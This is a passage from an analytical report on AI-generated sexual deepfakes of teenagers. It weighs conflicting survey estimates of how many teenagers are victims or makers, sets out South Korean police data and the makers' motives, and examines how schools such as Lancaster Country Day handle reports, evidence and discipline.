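None of this explains Steel's other figure, the 36.3% who said someone had made an image of them without permission. Steel and Thorn asked about the same act and used similar definitions. Thorn described deepfake nudes as realistic nude photos or videos of a real person, sometimes made with nudify or face-swapping apps. Steel described nudification tools as software that shows what people might look like without clothing, and also asked about general AI image tools. This difference in wording is too small to make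 Steel's figure six to nine times as high as Thorn's, so the gap must come from who answered the questions and how carefully.

The period a survey covers matters when comparing countries. UNICEF asked about the past year, while the American surveys asked about any time in the past. A lifetime figure can't be lower than a one-year figure for the same children, so 4% in one year is a higher rate than 4% ever. Nudification apps have been easy for children to use only since about 2023, which limits the difference between the two figures. If 2% of teenagers became victims each year and hardly any of them twice, about 6% would have been victims after three years.

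### Which families take part

All four surveys of American teenagers in the table drew on opt-in panels, which consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a reward. Qualtrics, the company that recruited Steel's sample, pays panel members with rewards such as gift cards and airline miles. Common Sense Media's teenagers received $5. The researchers set quotas so that the sample resembled the country in traits such as age, sex and race, and both Steel and Common Sense Media call their samples nationally representative. But quotas can't ensure that families who join a panel resemble other families in their use of nudification apps.

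Common Sense Media also gives a margin of sampling error of 2.7 percentage points. The usual formula for that margin assumes a random sample. For a panel of volunteers, it covers only the error from having a limited number of respondents, not any error from volunteers differing from the population being studied.

Parents then have to agree before a child can take part. In Steel's survey, they could read the whole questionnaire before deciding. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, 967 (10.6%) agreed. Steel acknowledges that the children of parents who refused for religious, social or other reasons may use these tools differently. Parents who already knew of a problem may also have been keener for their child to take part.

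This kind of selection can't by itself turn Thorn's 2% into Steel's 55.3%. If 2% of the teenagers in all 9,098 families had made an image, that would be about 182 teenagers, while Steel's 55.3% represents 308. Even if all 182 had taken part, they would have accounted for at most 33% of Steel's 557 usable answers.

That example uses the most extreme case possible. If makers had been three times as likely as other teenagers to end up in the sample, a true rate of 2% would have appeared as about 6%. The 2% starting figure may also be too low even if Thorn's survey was accurate, because it leaves out teenagers who used a nudification tool only on images of themselves. If all 308 answers are true, at least 3.4% of the teenagers in the families Steel approached must have made an image.

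The limit is looser for victims. If 5% of the teenagers in those families had been victims, there would have been about 455 victims, and Steel would need 202 of them to reach 36.3%. That is arithmetically possible, but about 44% of victims would have had to take part, compared with 4% of everyone else. It is hard to see why victims' families would be ten times as willing to participate.

UNICEF's surveys are the best designed of those discussed here because their results don't depend on who volunteers for a panel. Interviewers surveyed households in each country under a sampling plan meant to cover 91% to 100% of the population. However, a child answering questions at home may be reluctant to mention a fake nude.

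UNICEF's statement that 1.2 million children "disclosed" having had their images manipulated is misleading, because the surveys covered only about 11,000 children. Even if the rate had been 4% in every country, only about 440 would have disclosed this. The researchers reached 1.2 million by applying each country's rate to its population of children who use the internet. UNICEF calls the result "at least" 1.2 million, while Indicator calls it "as many as" 1.2 million. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, and for any one country it depends on disclosures from a few dozen children at most.

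### Careless answers and silence

In surveys about rare events, a few people who answer without reading can change the result a lot. If an event has happened to 2% of people, nearly all the wrong answers from people who tap at random will be false yeses, because the true answer for the other 98% is no.

How much random answers inflate the reported rate depends on the answer options. Steel's respondents could choose "I have never done this" or one of four ways of having done it, from once or twice to regularly, so a person tapping at random would count as a yes four times out of five. Thorn's options were yes, no and "prefer not to say", which would make it one time in three. If the true rate were 2% and one respondent in 20 tapped at random, the reported rate would be 5.9% with Steel's options and 3.6% with Thorn's.

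There are signs that Steel's sample included careless respondents. Of the 936 people who agreed to continue after a parent had consented, 264 (28%) gave an age outside the survey's range of 13 to 17. Some parents may have passed the link to a younger or older child, and some adults may have answered themselves. Steel excluded all 264, but since so many people were not who the panel company thought they were, others may have stayed in the sample by giving an age in the right range.

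Steel removed people who answered in less than half the median time or gave the same answer throughout, and a separate question tested whether respondents were paying attention, so random answers alone probably don't explain the result. To turn a true 5% into 36%, about four respondents in ten would have had to tap at random. Selection and carelessness together could inflate the figure more. If victims had been three times as likely to take part and one respondent in five had tapped at random, a true rate of 5% would have appeared as 27%, which is very high but still short of 36%, even under these harsh assumptions.

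A fifth of Steel's respondents said a parent was with them while they answered, and their answers didn't differ significantly from the others'. Steel takes this as a sign that the parents didn't influence the answers. But with a parent in the room, most teenagers would surely be less willing to report making naked pictures, so the lack of a significant difference could also mean that some respondents weren't taking the questions seriously. And since only about 110 respondents had a parent with them, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

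The lower estimates also include some false answers. If just 2% of Thorn's teenagers had wrongly said yes, between a third and a half of the victims it counted would not be victims. In both of its surveys, boys were at least as likely as girls to say that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, which is hard to reconcile with the school cases, where nearly all the known victims are girls. Automated programs can now complete online surveys too. Thorn used software to block them, and its staff checked the written answers every day for signs of them. Common Sense Media removed 136 people who failed its attention checks.

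Other errors push the low estimates down. A victim can't report an image she doesn't know about. According to Thorn, 27% of the 24 young people in the 2024 survey who admitted making deepfake nudes had never shared them. Makers also have good reason to keep quiet, since making such an image of a classmate is a crime. Teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey answered on a device that a parent had just handed them, which probably discouraged confessions.

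Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that Supreet Mann, who led that survey, thinks it may therefore understate how often teenagers make such content. Teenagers in later focus groups said the figures matched what they saw or seemed low, but there were only ten of them, and a teenager's sense of how many classmates do something rests partly on rumour.

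### What classmates have heard

The figures for victims can also be checked against what other students know. For *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit that works on civil rights online, polled 1,316 public high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents in the summer of 2024. It asked whether they had heard of a deepfake that showed someone connected with their school, or their child's school, during the previous school year. Among students, 40% had heard of such a deepfake and 15% had heard of a sexual one.

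Neither figure measures how many people were victims, since one image can lead every student in a school to answer yes. By the time of the walkout at Lancaster, nearly everyone in the upper school must have known. Laird and colleagues convert the 15% into 2.3 million high school students who had heard of a sexual deepfake, a number that is easy to misread as a count of students directly affected.

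The poll is more useful for setting an upper limit on how common the abuse is. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand* repeats it for the 2024–25 school year, the same year as Steel's survey, and finds that 12% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of anyone at their school. If 36% of teenagers had known of a fake nude of themselves, a typical class of 30 would have had about ten victims, and it is very unlikely that only 12% of students would have heard of even one case. Some of the images in Steel's survey may be from earlier years or from people outside the school, but that can't account for a gap this large.

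Thorn's data allow a similar check. In 2024, 10% of teenagers said they personally knew someone who was under 18 when another person made a deepfake nude of them. Only 37% of the 45 teenage victims in that survey had told friends they knew offline. If each teenager has five close friends and learns about a friend's case only when that friend tells them, about 11% would know of a case among their friends if 6% of teenagers were victims, and about half would if 36% were. The reported 10% is close to what the lower rate implies. The match is partly luck, because five friends is a guess and cases tend to cluster in particular schools, but no reasonable number of friends would make 36% fit.

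In the 2024 poll, 11% of teachers knew of a sexual deepfake connected with their school, a smaller share than among students. Of those teachers, 58% said it showed a student and 43% said it showed a teacher, administrator or other member of staff. In both years, about twice as many students had heard of someone sharing a real intimate image without consent as had heard of a sexual deepfake.

When RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed school principals, 13% said they had dealt with bullying that involved deepfakes. This is a share of schools, not pupils, and it includes fakes that weren't sexual. It also leaves out any incidents that principals didn't hear about.

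### Whether it is becoming more common

Thorn's two surveys are too small to show that the problem shrank between 2024 and 2025, even though the figure fell by a third, from 6% of 724 people to 4% of 657. The standard error measures how far a sample's result typically strays from the true figure by chance. For the difference between two percentages, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of people in each sample. Here it is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with a drop of 2 points.

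The fall from 6% to 4% is about 1.7 times the standard error, and researchers usually require at least twice the standard error before they treat a change as real. Rounding weakens the comparison further, because the 6% could be 5.6% and the 4% could be 4.4%. Thorn also weighted the answers to match the national population, which normally increases the error. Together, the two surveys suggest a rate of about 5%.

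The fall is also doubtful because Thorn asked teenagers whether they had ever been victims, so the rate can go down only when older victims turn 18 and leave the age group. About 14 months passed between the surveys, long enough for nearly a quarter of the teenagers to be replaced by younger ones. Even if there had been no new victims in that time, the rate would have fallen only from 6% to about 4.6%, so an end to new abuse could not by itself explain a true drop to 4%.

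The Center for Democracy & Technology's polls show a similar trend. Between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, the share who had heard of a sexual deepfake at school fell from 15% to 12% among students and from 11% to 8% among teachers. Both declines are just about large enough to be more than chance. But among parents the share rose from 7% to 10%, and the share who had heard of any kind of deepfake at school rose from 17% to 27%. Parents have the least direct knowledge of what happens at school, so news coverage probably explains much of the rise. None of these polls shows the steep growth that people might expect given the spread of the tools, though the polls stop in the summer of 2025.

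The rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC is not a reliable measure of how fast abuse is growing. NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it had gathered to train its AI models.

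A report of this kind usually means that an existing picture was found in a large collection of data. It counts as AI-related because an AI developer found it, and it isn't evidence that anyone has made a fake of a child. Scanning of training data probably accounts for most of the jump, although Bloomberg's figure covers the whole year and so doesn't give Amazon's exact share of the 440,000. The remaining reports may well have increased too, and they would be a much better guide to how common fakes are if NCMEC always published them separately.

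### Cases in the press

Indicator and the magazine WIRED used press reports to map 88 school cases with more than 640 victims. The map is good evidence that the abuse occurs in many places and follows similar patterns, but it can't show how common the abuse is. Many of the articles don't say how many students were involved, so the total leaves out an unknown number of victims even in the cases on the map. Journalists also tend to hear about a case only when a parent speaks out or the police bring charges.

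The four largest school cases described so far (Lancaster, Almendralejo, Westfield and Cascade) together have about 150 victims, equal to almost a quarter of the map's total. A few long police investigations therefore have a big influence on a count like this, and a country will seem to have more abuse if its reporters look for cases.

The surveys imply far more victims than the map shows. According to Laird and colleagues, the United States has 15.3 million public high school students. If 4% of them were victims, that would be more than 600,000 students, nearly a thousand times the number of victims on the map for the whole world. Two explanations are probably both true. Most cases never reach the press, as when an image goes to three friends who then delete it. And some teenagers who say yes in surveys are mistaken or not serious. But even a rate of 1% would mean about 150,000 students,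 so false answers alone can't explain the difference.

### The best-supported range

The best-supported estimate is that 4% to 6% of American teenagers know that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. Thorn's two surveys give the ends of this range, Common Sense Media's indirect figure falls inside it, and the share of teenagers who know a victim is consistent with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Burson ran all three surveys with opt-in panels, and any flaw in that method would affect them all. The true figure could be as low as 2%, or as high as 10% because many victims never find out. A figure of 36% could be right only if most other evidence about teenagers were wrong.

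Estimates of how many teenagers make such images are less reliable. In Thorn's surveys, 1% to 2% of teenagers admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else, and the true share is probably higher because people are reluctant to admit a crime. Common Sense Media's 8% is best read as an upper limit on a broader activity, much of which has no real victim.

UNICEF found that up to 4% of children in some countries outside the United States were victims within a single year. The 2.2% figure for adults predates the current generation of apps and may be out of date for younger people. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 8% of Americans aged 18 to 20, and 10% of the women in that group, said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

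A rate of 5% would mean 50 pupils in a school of 1,000, but victims aren't spread evenly across schools. One case at Lancaster involved 48 students, and many schools have never had a case that anyone knows of. A principal who wants to know how likely a case is will learn more from polls that ask students whether they've heard of one than from the share of students who are victims. In 2024–25, 12% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school. Some of them may have heard only a false rumour, but other students in the same schools will have heard nothing, so the share of students at schools with a case that year was probably higher than 12%.

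## Who makes the images, who is shown in them, and why

The number of suspects is public in seven of the school cases described so far: Lancaster, Almendralejo, North Carolina, Cascade, Edmonton, Radnor and Louisiana. Those cases had 28 suspects in total, all boys. But a girl who makes one fake of a rival and shows it to two friends will rarely reach the news, so the cases may overstate the proportion of makers who are male.

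### Boys and girls as makers

In a Common Sense Media survey, 11% of boys (about 70) and 4% of girls (about 24) had made AI sexual content. The difference is too large to be chance, though the figures include content that shows only the maker or no real person. Among teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 36% said it showed friends, peers or other acquaintances, and 27% said it showed a current or former partner.

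Thorn found no consistent gap between boys and girls when it asked only about making realistic nudes of somebody else. In its 2025 survey, 3% of girls and 1% of boys said they had made one, probably about ten girls and three boys. The year before, 2% of boys and 1% of girls said they had. Steel also found that use was similar across demographic groups.

These results conflict with the cases, but false answers could explain much of the difference. Suppose that 2% of boys and 0.2% of girls had really made a fake, a ratio of ten to one. If another 1% of each sex said yes by mistake, the survey would show 3% and 1.2%, a ratio of only 2.5 to one. With so few makers in each sample, chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

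Research on people who share real intimate images without consent is older and much larger. *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing*, a review of research on perpetrators, covers 48 studies that compared the sexes. More than half found that boys and men were more likely to do it, and the others found no significant difference. Debby Herbenick, an Indiana University professor who advised Common Sense Media, told Fowler that the gap Common Sense Media found also matches the data on sexual harassment in schools. Most makers are therefore very probably boys, but a policy that assumes they all are will miss some girls.

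### Police figures from South Korea

South Korea has some of the most detailed police figures. According to The Korea Herald, police began a year-long crackdown after the discovery in August 2024 of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew.

Most of the early suspects in South Korea were teenagers. The Korea Times (2024) reported in October 2024 that 411 of 506 deepfake suspects were teenagers, 78 were aged 10 to 14 and exempt from criminal liability, and 18 were 30 or older. *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) gives a different police count for 2024, with 318 people accused, but almost the same teenage share, 79%.

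Later figures mostly combine deepfakes with other online sex crimes, such as sharing secretly filmed videos. Jung's *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) gives the results of the crackdown that ended in October 2025. Seoul Shinmun's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026) and NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) report the latest figures, which police released on 16 June 2026.

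| Period | Offences | Suspects | Share in their teens |
|---|---|---|---|
| To late October 2024 | Sexual deepfakes | 506 | 81% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | All online sex crimes | 3,557 | 48% |
| Six months from 17 November 2025 | All online sex crimes | 1,506 | 47% |

People in their twenties made up another 31% of the latest group. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) puts the teenage share at nearly 62% for the year to October 2025. That figure is probably for deepfakes alone, since it is well above the 48% for all online sex crimes. If so, the teenage share of deepfake suspects fell from about four fifths to three fifths, perhaps because police began with school cases and reached older offenders later. More than 90% of deepfake suspects that year were still in their teens or twenties.

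Suspects are the makers whom police identify, and teenagers who pass a picture around their own school are easy to identify. Police are less likely to find someone who uses a foreign service to hide their identity, because foreign platforms answered only 58% of the 26,697 requests for data that Korean police sent them. Adults therefore probably make up a larger share of makers than of suspects.

Most victims are about the same age as the people who make the images. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's policy institute in Gyeonggi Province, found that both groups were mostly in their teens and twenties. The victims included school pupils, university students and soldiers.

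### Why so many boys say they are victims

In the school cases, nearly all the known victims are girls. Of the 24 young people who told Thorn in 2024 that they had made deepfake nudes of others, 74% had depicted someone female and 25% someone male, and some had done both. But in Thorn's 2025 survey, more teenage boys (5%) than teenage girls (2%) said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

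Small numbers partly explain the gap between boys and girls. Those percentages represent roughly 16 boys and 7 girls, and the difference is only about twice its standard error. But the same pattern appeared in 2024, when 7% of boys and 5% of girls said yes. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13% of the boys who had seen AI sexual content had seen some that depicted them, compared with 8% of the girls. Boys are unlikely to have had the higher figure in all three surveys by chance, though the surveys shared a method.

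Jokes and careless answers probably explain more. The whole gap in 2024 came from 13- and 14-year-olds, among whom 10% of boys and 4% of girls said they were victims. Among those aged 15 to 17, the figure was 5% for both. The youngest boys also gave odd answers elsewhere in that survey. They were more likely than older boys to say they had used the adult dating apps Hinge (11% against 6%) and Bumble (12% against 9%), while among girls, the older ones were more likely to say so. Some of these boys were probably exaggerating. Others may have had friends put their faces on naked bodies as a joke, which the survey would count as victimization but which differs greatly from what happened in Lancaster.

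In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, 18% of teenage boys and 9% of teenage girls had some experience of nude deepfakes, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That included seeing one or knowing someone who used a nudification app. Another reason boys answer yes more often is that those who spend more time around the apps are more likely to become the subject of a joke and to hear about it.

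In Thorn's 2025 survey, teenage boys and girls reported sextortion at the same rate, with 6% of each having received threats over a sexual image, real or fake. Even if a fifth of those threats involved fakes, that would be about 1% of boys and 1% of girls.

Girls are also less likely to find out about images of themselves. Of Thorn's 24 makers, 27% had never shown the images to anyone, and boys who pass a picture around their own group chat have good reason to keep it from the girl. This surely lowers the share of girls who report being victims, but it cannot alone explain the gap between the surveys and the cases. If 5% of boys were victims and there were ten girl victims for every boy victim, half of all girls would be victims, far more than any credible survey suggests.

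The boys' figure therefore probably mixes jokes, false answers and some serious cases, including blackmail of the kind Elijah Heacock faced. Among people aged 18 to 20, 10% of women and 6% of men said they were victims, which is closer to the pattern we would expect from the cases.

### Motives

The most direct evidence on motives comes from Thorn's 24 makers, who gave their reasons in their own words. Many had more than one audience or reason, so the motives below overlap.

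| Motive | Evidence | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A 15-year-old boy said he did it "just to see what it would look like" | It is the least embarrassing answer to give |
| Arousal | An 18-year-old man gave this as his reason, and 27% of the makers kept the images to themselves | Some may have meant to share them and lost their nerve |
| Status in a group | An 18-year-old woman said she was dared, and 30% of the makers shared images with people at their school | Sharing a picture does not prove that the maker wanted to impress anyone |
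| Revenge | A 14-year-old boy wanted to get back at people who had bullied him | It rests on one answer, though the many images of ex-partners suggest there are more |
| Bullying | 26% of the makers showed the image to the person in it | Some may have meant it as a joke or as flirting |
| Money | Organised blackmailers use fakes, and promoters earn credits | Thorn does not list it among its makers' reasons |

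A maker's motives can change after the picture is made. Herbenick says research on teenage sexting has long found flirtation and curiosity mixed with bullying and harassment. A boy may make a picture alone out of curiosity and send it to his friends a week later after a quarrel with the girl. An estimate of how many makers are "only curious" would therefore mean little, even from a sample much larger than 24.

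### What makers believe, and how they find the tools

Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects saw their acts as entertainment to share with friends. Many also said they had not realised it was a serious offence, according to Jung, but suspects have an obvious reason to tell police this. 백 and 박 take nearly the opposite view. They connect offenders' motives to a spreading culture of flouting moral rules among people who grew up online, which implies that offenders know they are breaking a rule.

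American surveys suggest that a sizable minority of teenagers don't know the law on deepfake nudes. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 20% of teenagers thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, and boys and girls were equally likely to think so. If the teenagers who make these images know the law as well as others do, about four in five know it is illegal.

About 9% of young people in that survey saw no harm in the images, and another 7% said it depended. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 82% of boys and 90% of girls thought the images were harmful. The most common reason for seeing no harm was that the images are fake. Of the 194 people who saw no harm or said it depended, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the image was real, which some of the Lancaster mothers feared would happen.

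Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had seen AI sexual content whether making it without permission should be illegal, and 72% of girls and 57% of boys strongly agreed. Nearly a quarter of these teenagers thought such content was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Boys take the matter somewhat less seriously than girls, but the gap in attitudes is much smaller than the gap in making the content, so teaching boys to take it as seriously as girls do would probably reduce the abuse but not end it.

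Makers found the tools in the same places where investigators have found advertisements for them. Of the 24 makers in Thorn's research, 71% had learned about the tools on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link that someone sent them. Seventy percent got the app from an app store, while 30% said they had not needed to download anything. Some also named ordinary photo editors, which a ban on nudification apps would not cover. Teenagers in Common Sense Media's focus groups stressed how easy it was to make the images, and one 17-year-old boy said, "you can just do it right there".

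These percentages come from very few people (71% is about 17), but they agree with the tests of the app stores. Internet Matters (2024) also says that British users could get the tools through mainstream search engines and app stores. A quarter of the makers had received a direct link, so a school that finds one user has some reason to ask who else has the app.

### Adults who target people around them

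An adult may target a colleague out of a grievance, as Darien did at Pikesville, or for sexual reasons. On 16 September 2026, police in South Korea arrested an officer from a Seoul police station on suspicion of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew, over more than two years in the force. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he is also accused of distributing deepfakes through Telegram. Investigators found about 5,600 images and videos in his possession, including about 1,600 of child sexual abuse.

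Adults with a sexual interest in children can use the same tools on pupils, neighbours or relatives. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) bases its explanation on a standard model of sexual offending, which separates the motive, such as sexual interest in children, from the circumstances that make it easier to act on, such as access to a child and the absence of supervision. A nudification tool changes the circumstances, because a teacher or coach who is never alone with a child can still use a team photograph, and a model running on his own computer leaves no record with a provider.

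Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that easy access and a low sense of risk may draw in people who would otherwise not have offended. This is plausible, but it is a theory about individuals and does not estimate how many adults make such images. The Korean figures include few suspects over 30, though adults who keep the images to themselves are the makers police are least likely to find.

### Whom victims tell, and what might deter makers

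Victims tell their parents less often than other young people say they would. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 62% of those who had never been victims said they would tell a parent or another trusted relative, but only 34% of the 82 victims had done so. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because a larger share of the victims were aged 18 to 20, and adults are less likely to tell their parents. Among teenagers alone, 72% of non-victims said they would tell and 48% of victims had.

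| Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Would do it if it happened | Victims who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 72% | 48% |
| Report the person to the police | 51% | 30% |
| Report the person to the school | 45% | 34% |
| Report the person to the app or platform | 55% | 39% |
| Tell friends they know offline | 24% | 37% |

Only 45 of the victims were teenagers, so each figure in the last column could easily be off by ten points. Telling friends is the exception to the pattern, which fits the school cases, where other students usually knew before any adult did.

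Banerji (2025), in *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets*, writes that victims who sought no help kept quiet out of shame, self-blame and fear of not being believed. Those reasons are plausible, but Thorn took them from earlier research on other online harms and did not ask these victims why they kept quiet. Some may have thought the picture too silly to mention. In the Common Sense Media survey, teenagers most often said they would be more likely to tell an adult about AI sexual content if they knew the adult would understand (59%) or would not blame them (53%). Nearly half wanted to know that they would keep their devices.

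This silence matters for deterrence because the threat of punishment works only on people who think they may be caught. If 27% of makers never share the image, and 30% of teenage victims who know about such an image of themselves go to the police, the police will hear from the victim in at most about 22% of cases. The real share is lower because many victims of shared images also never learn of them. Tips from other students raise the chance of being caught, but in Lancaster a tip led to nothing for six months.

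Daily reports of deepfake sex crimes in South Korea fell during a highly publicised crackdown, from 17.57 in the second week of September 2024 to 2.86 in late October, according to The Korea Times. Fear of arrest may have stopped some makers, but the September figure also included a rush of victims coming forward after the Telegram rooms made the news. Over the following year police counted 1,553 deepfake cases, or more than four a day, so the fall did not continue.

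A longer maximum sentence is unlikely to deter a 14-year-old who acts on a dare and does not expect to be caught. Removing the app from the store, or warning him clearly before he uploads a photograph, affects him while he is deciding. His friends can also influence him, because he often wants them to see the picture, and any of them can report it or refuse to look. These measures probably work less well against revenge, since a boy who is angry with a particular girl has more reason to look for another tool.

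An adult who makes these images alone with a downloaded model isn't trying to impress friends and doesn't need an app store. Police can look for him in the chat rooms where people trade such images, but if he never shares his, they may discover the images only when they search his devices for another reason.

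## How schools respond

School staff often hear of a sexual deepfake second-hand. For example, a girl may tell a counsellor that boys are talking about a nude picture of her, but she has not seen it and does not know who has it. The counsellor has to decide that day whom to call, what to write down, and how to support her through the rest of the school day and the journey home.

### The first report

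In 2025, girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Louisiana heard from boys that there were fake nudes of them. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), the girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making the pictures and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok. The principal said her investigation made no progress that day because no student took responsibility. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. One 13-year-old's father said a talk with the counsellor that morning led him to believe it was "just hearsay and rumors".

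Both checks were likely to turn up nothing whether or not the pictures existed. Someone who has made an illegal picture has good reason to deny it, and Snapchat normally deletes pictures soon after people open them. The most useful witnesses were the boys who had told the girls, because they could say what they had seen and on whose phone. More girls also came forward as victims, which made a false rumour less likely.

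Lancaster Country Day School, where two boys made about 350 fake nudes, received an anonymous tip in November 2023. The families of 13 students allege that staff did little more than interview the accused boy, who denied the accusation, and that they questioned no other students and examined no devices. Bot Mutiny summarises these claims from the second amended complaint, which the families filed in federal court on 23 November 2026. No court has ruled on them. If staff questioned nobody else, they missed at least one classmate who had seen an image that a boy sent to the wrong chat that month.

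The investigator has to be someone the case does not personally affect. Issaquah High School, near Seattle, assigned the investigation to a staff member who was also a victim of an AI-generated nude, according to a police report that 404 Media obtained.

### Calling the police

State law generally requires American school staff, as "mandated reporters", to report suspected child abuse to the police or a child protection agency. Legislators wrote many of these laws with abuse by adults in mind, so a teacher may not be sure whether a fake image made by a classmate counts as abuse. At Issaquah, the police heard about the images from three separate parents, not from the school.

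The Lancaster suit depends largely on this step. The families allege that nobody at the school passed the tip to the state's child abuse hotline, the local police or any other law enforcement agency. In July 2026 the school asked the court to dismiss an earlier version of the suit. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argues that it neglected no legal duty because the tip came through Safe2Say Something, the tip line of the state Attorney General's Office, which is itself a law enforcement agency. The school says the office could have investigated or referred the case to local police but chose not to. It also says it investigated the matter itself and reported its findings to the office in December 2023.

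A spokesperson for the office had described its role differently in 2024, saying in WHYY's *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school* that the team generally sends tips to "the respective law enforcement or school personnel for review" and had done so here. If the tip went only to the school, the office and the school may each have thought the other was responsible for calling the police.

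The judge may accept the school's legal argument, but the school's judgment is harder to defend. The state office had only the tip, whereas the school knew the boy and his classmates and could have phoned the local police in a few minutes. Schools have reason to be cautious, since a false rumour can put an innocent boy through a police inquiry. A school can reduce that risk by telling the police exactly what it heard and from whom, without presenting it as fact.

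### Keeping evidence without copying it

An adult who hears about a picture may ask a student to forward it or may photograph the screen. This creates another copy, which is CSAM if the person shown is under 18, and another adult has then seen the victim's picture. *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026) describes how Daniel Krause, the principal of an Illinois high school, prepares his staff so that a teacher who receives such a picture from a student knows whom to report it to without looking at it. Hollingsworth (2026), in *AP report*, quotes similar advice from Laura Tierney, whose company teaches responsible social media use. She tells students to collect evidence, such as who is spreading the image, without downloading anything.

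Staff can still write down the app, the usernames, the members of the group chat, the time and the reporting student's own words. If a student hands over a phone, staff can keep it for the police without searching it. Police, unlike schools, can require a company to preserve a user's records for 90 days while they seek a court order. This is another reason to call the police early, especially when the pictures were on an app that deletes them.

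When staff follow the rule against looking, nobody at the school can say how bad the images are. At Radnor, the girls and their parents never saw the videos, and what the boy made is still disputed. Having a teacher watch them would not have settled the question either, since the boy could have shown only the mildest one.

### The rest of the school day

The 13-year-old in Louisiana went back to the counsellor in the afternoon and asked to call her father, but says she was not allowed to. On the bus home she saw a classmate showing one of the pictures to a friend. She attacked a boy she suspected and urged others to join in. The school expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks at an alternative school. She says the boy did not have to go there, and her lawyers allege that the school did not discipline him. The sheriff's department charged two boys over the images and did not charge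 her.

The school had some grounds for punishing her. Several students had joined an attack on a boy whom nobody had yet found responsible, and a principal can't let students settle accusations by fighting. But the punishment is much harder to justify because she had asked for help twice that day, and the school then put her on a bus with students who had the pictures. Calling her father or putting an adult on the bus would probably have prevented the fight.

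Schools can also expose a victim while trying to help her. Francesca Mani, a victim at Westfield High School in New Jersey, told The New York Times that administrators quietly took some boys aside for questioning but called the girls to the office by name over the intercom. Anyone who had heard about the pictures could work out whom they showed.

Some victims say they never got help. A family in Calabasas, California, accuses its school district of failing to respond adequately to reports over seven months, according to Stallworth (2025), in *School district facing legal action over alleged nude photos incident*. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Banerji that even an adult's first reaction to a report can strongly affect how a student recovers.

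### Discipline and what parents hear

Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, limits how quickly a school can punish a student for sexual harassment. Education Law Center (2026) notes that the Trump administration has gone back to enforcing the 2020 Title IX rules. Those rules require a school to finish a formal process before it punishes someone for sexual harassment. In the meantime, the school can remove a student who poses an immediate threat, change timetables or tell students to stay apart. A school can punish a fight on a bus more quickly because it breaks an ordinary school rule and has plenty of witnesses. This may help explain how a school can expel a victim for fighting before it has dealt with the boys she accuses.

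Parents often learn what happened from their children. In December 2025, the girls at Radnor heard about the videos from boys. That night one boy wrote in a Snapchat conversation, "Nobody tell their parents," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One mother realised how serious it was by reading her daughter's texts, and parents emailed the school the next morning asking for an investigation. A mother later said that her daughter "just felt like no one believed her". Parents told 404 Media that the administration had failed the girls in the following weeks, and the school and the police gave conflicting accounts.

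In Lancaster, the families allege that the school did not notify the parents of potential victims after the tip. They also say that when parents later asked why it had not acted, an administrator told them "boys will be boys". Two former students of a Utah high school make a similar accusation in a lawsuit they filed in October 2026 over real and fake nude photographs. They say their principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). Neither remark has been proved.

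Administrators can also lose their jobs if they lose parents' trust. In November 2024, Lancaster parents threatened to sue unless the head of the school and the president of its board resigned within 48 hours, Government Technology reported. Within days the board was working to replace both, according to Fortune (2024).

A school that knows which students the fake pictures show should phone their parents before it writes to everyone else. It should tell these parents what it knows, whom it has told and what will happen the next day, and ask them not to look for the pictures. It usually can't share much about the punishment of the student responsible, because American privacy law protects students' disciplinary records. The victim's parents may therefore not see that the school has acted, so it helps to explain the restriction at the start.

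### When a school is legally responsible

Title IX allows a student to sue a school over harassment by another student. Under the US Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education*, the school is liable only if it was "deliberately indifferent" to harassment it knew about, meaning that its response was clearly unreasonable given what it knew. A slow or clumsy response isn't enough to make it liable. The table shows how the test applies to the Lancaster suit, in which the court has not yet made any findings.

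| What the family must show | How it applies at Lancaster |
|---|---|
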